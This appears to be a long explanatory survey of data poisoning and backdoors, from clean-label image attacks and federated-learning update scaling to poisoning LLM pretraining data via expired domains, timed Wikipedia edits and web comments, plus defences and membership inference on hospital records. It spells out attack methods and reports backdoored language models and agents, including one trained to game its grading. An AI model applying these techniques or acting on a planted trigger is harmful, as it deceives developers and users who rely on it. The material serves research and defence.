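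The attack is highly effective when the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 trials on images of dogs and fish, each with a different target and one poisoned image, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The test made the attack easier, however, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit almost any set of labels.

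A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained all the layers, because the early layers learned to tell the dog from the fish again. To prevent this, the attack used 50 poisoned images made from different bases, each with a faint copy of the target blended in at up to 30% opacity. That worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. The victim's network started from pretrained weights, which is easier for the attacker than training from scratch.

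Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks trained from scratch. If the attacker could simply insert the target image with a false label $y'$, training would follow the gradient of the loss on that pair. Their method, gradient matching, makes small changes $\delta_i$ to $P$ correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. It minimises

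$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_w \ell(f_w(x_t), y'), \quad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_w \ell(f_w(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

$B$ is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. When $B$ is near 0, each ordinary training step on the poisoned images also pushes the network towards mislabelling the target. The attacker computes the gradients on one trained network and relies on them staying aligned at the different weights the victim's network passes through during training. This avoids the repeated training runs that exact poisoning would require, and poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

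Changing 0.05% of the ImageNet training images, by no more than 8 out of 255 in any colour value, made a new network mislabel the target 80% of the time. Success depended on how well the attacker anticipated the victim's training. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of images poisoned, the attack always worked if the victim trained on the images as they were, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim randomly cropped and flipped them. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker simulated the crops and flips while making the poison.

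In a stricter test with 100 targets, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the network design it was made for and 8% on a quite different one. Using several designs to make the poison raised the success rate on the different design to 35%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a training service whose workings the researchers couldn't see, the wrong label ranked first in one run out of five. They tried only one target there, so this result shows only that such an attack is possible.

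Both clean-label methods target one image chosen before training. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a smuggler who wants a luggage scanner to pass a particular bag. The smuggler doesn't have to alter the bag afterwards, but the poisoning doesn't help with a different bag. A backdoor like the one in BadNets works on any stop sign that someone can put the sticker on, including signs the attacker hadn't seen before training. It also leaves more evidence, because all the triggered inputs have something in common. A defence that searches for a trigger won't find one if the attacker poisoned the model against a single unaltered image.

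### Other ways into the training

The attacker in BadNets is a company that trains the network for a customer. The customer chooses the design and keeps a private test set, but the company can change the training data, the training settings or the finished weights.

A downloaded model carries a similar risk, even if the user retrains part of it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US network and retrained its final, fully connected layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network labelled 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the yellow square. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the square itself explains little of the drop. The backdoor survived because retraining did not change the earlier layers, which detect the trigger. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the model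 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can attack the average directly. With $n$ participants sending updates $u_k$, the server computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k$$

Suppose there are 100 participants and the model $w$ has almost finished learning, so the honest updates nearly cancel. The attacker trains a backdoored model $w'$ locally and sends $100\,(w' - w)$. The server divides by 100 when it averages the updates, which cancels the attacker's multiplication, so it installs $w'$ in a single round.

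Limiting the length of each update stops this, but an attacker who takes part in many rounds or controls many participants can still move the model gradually. The server could take the median of each parameter's updates instead of the average, because a small minority of participants can't shift the median far. But the median also discounts honest participants with unusual data, such as a hospital that treats a rare disease. The server often can't inspect individual updates, because some systems hide them to protect privacy.

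Training also depends on random numbers, which set the initial weights, the order of the examples and the random changes to images. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed how common machine learning software produces them. The programs use a formula to turn a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers, so anyone who knows the seed can compute the whole sequence. Keras used a fixed piece of text as its default seed, and some other tools used the system clock.

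Prabhu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that planted backdoors by controlling the order of the training examples or the random changes to images, but don't demonstrate a new one. Ordering attacks work much as gradient matching does. An attacker can choose batches of clean images whose gradients resemble those of poisoned ones, so an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. The paper's tool, RNGGuard, finds where a program uses random numbers and replaces insecure generators with secure ones. It protects developers whose software is insecure, but not customers of a dishonest training company, which can switch the tool off.

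### Finding and removing backdoors

One family of defences looks for training images with unusual features. Within the class "speed limit", the features of honest images vary in many ways, while the poisoned ones tend to differ from the rest in the same direction. Spectral Signatures, from 2018, finds the direction $v$ in which the features of a class vary most and scores each image by

$$s_i = \langle h(x_i) - \bar{h},\, v \rangle^2$$

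where $\bar{h}$ is the class average. The defender discards the images with the highest scores and retrains. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) instead compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space, which suits feature collision, since a poisoned dog sits among fish.

These filters did little better than guessing against gradient matching, because the features of its poisoned images were distributed like those of clean ones. Geiping and colleagues got better results with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example. But they had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to bring the attack's success rate below 15%.

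Another approach tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes clean images receive that label:

$$\min_{m,\,q} \; \sum_i \ell\big(f_w((1-m) \odot x_i + m \odot q),\, t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels to replace, $q$ holds the new colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Making a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit normally requires changing much of the picture. If a tiny patch is enough for one label but not for the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The method searches for a small patch that works on every image, so it is less suited to triggers that cover the whole image or vary between images.

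Pruning aims to remove the dedicated backdoor neurons that Gu and colleagues observed. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and retrains briefly on clean data to recover lost accuracy. An attacker who expects this can remove the inactive neurons first and plant the backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate.

Some defences check each input as it arrives. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and flags it if the label never changes, since a trigger keeps forcing the same label. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), adaptive attacks can make the labels for triggered inputs vary as much as those for clean ones. Similar attacks weaken SCAn, which looks for two separate groups of features within a class, and TeCo, which measures how consistently a label holds up as the image is increasingly corrupted.

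*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent comparison of defences. It reviewed 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Only about 58% of the proposed defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker in their original papers, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet. The table gives averages over several attacks and network designs on CIFAR-100.

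| Defence | Method | Backdoor success, 1% of images poisoned | Backdoor success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Discards images with unusual features | 63.5% | 95.3% | 57.9% |
| NAD | Retrains on clean images, guided by a fine-tuned copy | 33.2% | 25.0% | 64.5% |
| I-BAU | Searches for triggers and trains the model to ignore them | 24.6% | 26.2% | 40.2% |
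| Meta-Sift | Selects a clean subset of the data before training | 22.7% | 68.3% | 12.3% |

NAD offers the best compromise here, but on ImageNet it ruined the model's accuracy. Meta-Sift was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. There it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and backdoor success below 1% against three kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors generally recognised models with a BadNets backdoor but missed Narcissus, a backdoor planted with correct labels. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. But a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't easily tune for it, so the default results are a reasonable guide to what a user would get.

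### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these defences rely on a detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoored model may have no difference that anyone could find in a feasible amount of time. They gave separate proofs for testers who can only query the model and for testers who can also inspect its weights.

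Their construction against testers who can only query the model works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether part of each input, such as the last digits of the numbers on a loan application, is a valid signature of the rest, and changes the answer if it is. If one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography assumes, nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. A tester who reads the weights may well notice the extra component, but that doesn't reveal how to trigger it.

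The proof against testers who see everything covers a much narrower class of models. A random Fourier feature network computes

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i)\big) \right)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution and trains only the $w_i$. The dishonest trainer picks a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k \rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, reversing its sign and flipping the label. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Telling these numbers from an honest trainer's would require solving a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Filters such as Spectral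 Signatures must therefore fail unless they can solve that problem.

This is weaker in practice than it sounds. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the two constructions that withstand full inspection apply to networks with one hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution. Modern image classifiers are quite different. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also get the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the Fourier network than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

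Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer chooses the matrix so that it maps a secret vector $z$ almost to zero, which makes the inputs $x$ and $x + z$ produce nearly the same output. If the matrix compresses strongly enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish it from a truly random one. The backdoor could cause a false match between different inputs, but the attacker can't freely choose the label. The proof also requires that the later layers never greatly stretch or shrink differences between their inputs, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

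Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches a model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

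Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither did better than chance. The proof doesn't cover tampering with weights or random numbers, or poisoned inputs optimised for a secret trigger. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get.

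A customer can still defend against a provably undetectable backdoor in several ways. Retraining from scratch on trusted data, with the customer's own random numbers, removes the backdoor but defeats most of the purpose of hiring a trainer. The customer can instead supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them, although producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself.

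Brief retraining of the finished model is a less dependable defence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that its answers stay the same but gradient descent never changes its weights, which would protect a signature backdoor. A customer who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to reject the model. A safer method against the signature backdoor is to train a new network on the old one's answers to ordinary inputs. The old network answers inputs made without the key just as a clean model would, so the new network does not learn the backdoor.

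Adding random noise to inputs, as in randomized smoothing, cancels a backdoor if the change that activates it is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a dishonest trainer can also mislabel a whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the noisy copies all get the same wrong answer. They propose querying the model on inputs that are far apart. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear rule, then $f(x) = f(x+u) - f(u)$ for any $u$. With $u$ chosen suitably at random, $x+u$ and $u$ both look like ordinary inputs, on which an accurate model is usually right, and repeating the process with other values of $u$ reduces the error. This removes the backdoor without detecting it, but only if the correct answers follow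 a nearly linear, polynomial or similarly simple rule. The labels of road-sign photographs follow no obvious rule of that kind.

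## Language models: poisoned text in web-scale training data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Unlike the dishonest trainer in BadNets, an outsider can't tamper with the training run, but anyone can publish text on the web. To poison a model this way, an attacker has to get enough text into the training data, and its effect has to survive the fine-tuning.

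### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways for an attacker to place chosen material in well-known data sets. The first works on large collections of captioned images. Their maintainers usually publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Anyone who wants the data downloads each image from its address, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve different images from the same addresses. The captions don't change, because they are part of the list.

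In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, or in the similar COYO-700M for $60. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses.

The researchers tested whether people still downloaded such lists by buying expired domains from ten data sets and logging the requests. They returned only error messages, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

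The second weakness affects text from Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot program copied English articles in a fixed order at a nearly steady speed, so an attacker could predict when it would reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the other two times come from the previous one. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. An edit made shortly before a page is copied remains in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

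Carlini and colleagues used past records of how fast volunteers reverted edits to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median for the other languages they studied was about 8%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

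Both weaknesses have remedies. The maintainer of an image list can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Six data sets have added hashes, and the researchers added a check to the most popular download program. The check fully protects against swapped images, but it also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large lists that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

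For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that trusted editors' corrections could be added. Past records suggest that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web, and an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on someone else's page would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then processed the pages with the open-source tools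 behind Dolma 3, a public training set. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages with preserved comments passed the filters. The chance of success on a random page is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if all of them had comment sections. Both figures are probably too low, because many sites block automated comments and the researchers posted nothing on live sites. AI companies may also filter their data differently.

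### A constant number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had previously expressed the strength of such attacks as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, reported that poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to create a backdoor. Developers normally train larger models on more text, but that study used the same amount for models of every size, so it couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

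Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half that amount of text and on twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

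Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger and writing normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output, which is low for fluent text and high for gibberish, on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 when the trigger was present.

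With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which gives

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

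| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the attack requires a constant number of poisoned documents, it becomes easier as models and their training sets grow, because a larger data set draws on more pages where someone could place the same 250 documents. An attack that required a constant percentage of the training data would instead become harder, and the attacker would need 250,000 documents for a model trained on 12 trillion tokens.

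The trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text provides few examples that contradict the link between the trigger and gibberish. This probably explains much of the result. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

Further experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its training. The researchers resumed training from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many fell in the same training batch, perhaps because the model then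 made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach, but an attacker could infiltrate a contractor that writes examples or rates a model's answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. To make it switch to German at least 80% of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

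The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In one test with GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The "near-constant" figure of 250 therefore applies to one training method and one behaviour and is not a universal threshold.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack whose success seems to depend on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack fine-tunes a model to favour a chosen person or institution. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. But 2,000 poisoned examples may already have been enough at any percentage, so this comparison doesn't show that the percentage matters. A better test would hold the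 number of poisoned examples constant and add clean ones.

The percentage clearly matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much the poison raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ approximately followed a power law,

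$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training text and $C$ and $a$ vary with the model and the length of training. Adding clean text to a fixed amount of poison lowers $\varepsilon$, so it reduces this kind of damage. Dilution helps much less against a backdoor, since clean text has little bearing on what the model does after a rare trigger.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

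Adding clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In the main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same parameters as the model that generated the data.

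A fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. Qwen trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. For Gemma, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. Longer training did not cause the increase, because Qwen still gave no German answers after the same number of training steps on poisoned lists alone. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

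Every poisoned example combines a task, continuing a list of numbers, with a trigger, the name Michael. The poisoned data doesn't show which of the two goes with German, and training tends to associate German with the task, the more prominent feature. Ordinary conversations don't involve that task, so the German never appears in them. Adding clean examples, which contain the same task without the German, leaves the name as the only feature that predicts German.

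Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that appears after the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ stays at about 0.06 however much clean data there is, so a minimum amount of poison is still necessary. Because the constants were chosen for illustration, the close match with the measured 72% is not independent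 evidence for the theory. The formula also does not explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals from another model. The researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added and the label changed to 7. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 normal images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of normal 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the type of clean data mattered more than the amount.

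Developers sometimes train a model on examples of bad behaviour under a prompt that explicitly asks for it, hoping that the model won't behave that way under other prompts. Clarke and colleagues tried this on Qwen, using examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. When they trained Qwen only on these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under the prompt requesting bad behaviour were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When four-fifths of the examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, that rate rose to 15.7%, and the rate under the normal prompt was 4.5%.

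These are small models, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves and didn't test pretraining. When the clean lists were replaced with general instruction data, which doesn't share the poisoned examples' task, the models produced no German. The practical risk is that a developer may test a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, see no effect, and then mix it with the kind of clean data that brings out the backdoor.

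### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The 250-document result comes from models that had only been pretrained, and the planted behaviour, producing gibberish, is about the simplest an attacker could choose. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* goes beyond this evidence in stating that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size".

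In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. This test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so precisely, although ordinary safety training would oppose a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers.

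Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, by making 0.1% of the pretraining text favour one of them. This made a model with 1.3 billion parameters prefer the favoured company 19 percentage points more often. After clean fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that increase remained, compared with 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters. In this study, less of the effect remained in larger models.

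Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model carried out the attacker's chosen action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

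Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the weaker trigger. After all later training, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% when 0.1% of the text was poisoned. This was a single run, but it used ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack and had far less effect. An attacker who wants a model to take harmful actions after full training may therefore need many more than 250 documents.

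The studies differ in the behaviour planted, the form of the poison and the later training, so we can't tell from them why the effect of size was reversed. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) adds some evidence that size increases the risk. It tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. Later training may well weaken a backdoor, but for now developers can't rely on it to remove one.

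### Filtering, deduplication and records of origin

Developers already filter web text for quality, which removes some poison by accident. In the study by Graf and colleagues, simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages with poisoned comments. A language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the three filters removed 94.5% of these pages, but also 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so the poison itself had little effect on whether a page was removed.

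When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to catch a larger share of them as the attacker adds more. If the attack needs 250 documents, the filter has to catch more than 90% when 2,500 reach it and more than 99% when 25,000 do. Filters can find gibberish fairly easily, but Hu and colleagues also used poison that read like normal technical writing. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that even strong data-level defences had little effect on its attack.

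Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims, as expected, since a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents from the training data, didn't change how many poisoned comments survived in tests by Graf and colleagues. The tool compared whole documents, so it didn't match two different pages that contained the same comment. A tool that looked for repeated passages might catch identical comments, but an attacker could reword each one.

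Provenance records show where each document came from, when it was collected and whether it has changed since. The hashes on image lists are the best-tested example. They reliably detect a file that changed after the maintainer recorded it, but offer no protection if the file was already poisoned. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page. These measures target the route their attack uses, but the researchers didn't test them. Developers would also lose some useful text, since many good discussions are on open forums.

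Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data from several sources, which could remove a backdoor's trigger. In their German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers, but the researchers knew the trigger.

According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check the origin of their data and to make the systems resistant to manipulated training data. The evidence so far doesn't show that any method reliably provides this resistance.

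### Attempts outside the laboratory

Several groups have tried to influence AI systems through public text. ExecutiveGov describes a coordinated attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. But many chatbots search the web while answering, so a citation may only mean that the chatbot found the page in a search. To show that the network had poisoned a model's training data, researchers would have to find the network's claims in answers given without a search and rule out other sources for them.

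*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) reports that as late as February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. This shows that false text can reach an AI's answers. But AI Overviews summarise search results, so here too the text may not have come through training.

Other people poison data as a protest. Nightshade, a tool that researchers in Chicago presented in 2023, lets artists alter their pictures so that a model trained on them confuses dogs with cats, for example. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. Doing this is much harder than planting a backdoor, because general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so the activists would have to supply a substantial part of it.

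Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by searching two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the smaller collection, whose new owner showed advertisements. None of these cases demonstrates that an outsider has planted a backdoor in a deployed language model, but normal testing would probably miss such a backdoor.

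## Hospital records: telling who was in the training data

Whether a record was in the training data can be a secret. If a hospital trains a model to predict the right dose of a drug, and trains it only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used learns that the person has the disease. The attacker needs the details about the person that the model takes as input, such as age, weight and test results, but these need not include the diagnosis.

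In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested membership inference on public records of hospital stays in Texas between 2006 and 2009. Each record lists diagnoses (including schizophrenia), causes of injury (including drug misuse), procedures, and general details such as age and length of stay. The researchers gave 10,000 records to Google's Prediction API, a service that trained models for customers without revealing how. The model predicted which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone.

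The researchers then tested the attack on an equal number of training records and other records. Of the records it identified as members, 65.7% were in the training data, compared with 50% for guessing. For more than 20 of the 100 procedures, the figure was above 85%. The researchers didn't try to identify any patients, and the data covered every kind of illness, so membership would not have revealed a particular disease. If a model were trained only on patients with one disease, the same attack could reveal that a person had it.

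### Shadow models and overfitting

A model often gives more confident answers on records it was trained on, but the attacker has to find out how much more. Shokri and colleagues did this with shadow models, which are surrogates whose training data the attacker knows. The attacker collects records similar to the target's and trains several shadow models on different samples of them. If the target's algorithm is secret, the attacker trains them with the same commercial service that trained the target. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and with records it has never seen, labels the answers "in" or "out", and trains another classifier to tell them apart. Finally, the attacker gives this classifier the target model's answer for a record to predict whether that record was in the training data.

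The hospital attack used ten shadow models. Tests on shopping records showed that training shadow models on similar real records helps but isn't essential. With real records, 93.5% of the records that the attack identified as members were members. When the attacker knew only how often customers bought each product and made up records to match, the figure was 79.5%. It was 89.6% when the attacker searched for made-up records that the target classified confidently, which took about 156 queries per record, but this version found only about half of the members.

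The main cause of the leak is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. The table shows results for models trained by Google's service.

| Data | Number of classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Share of identified "members" who were members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
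| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Places visited | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The census model was almost equally accurate on its training records and on new ones, and the attack on it was no better than guessing. But factors other than this accuracy gap also matter. The gap was about 33 points for both the model of places visited and the 100-class purchase model, yet the purchase model leaked far more. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to store more information about its data, and it also gives the attacker more output values to examine.

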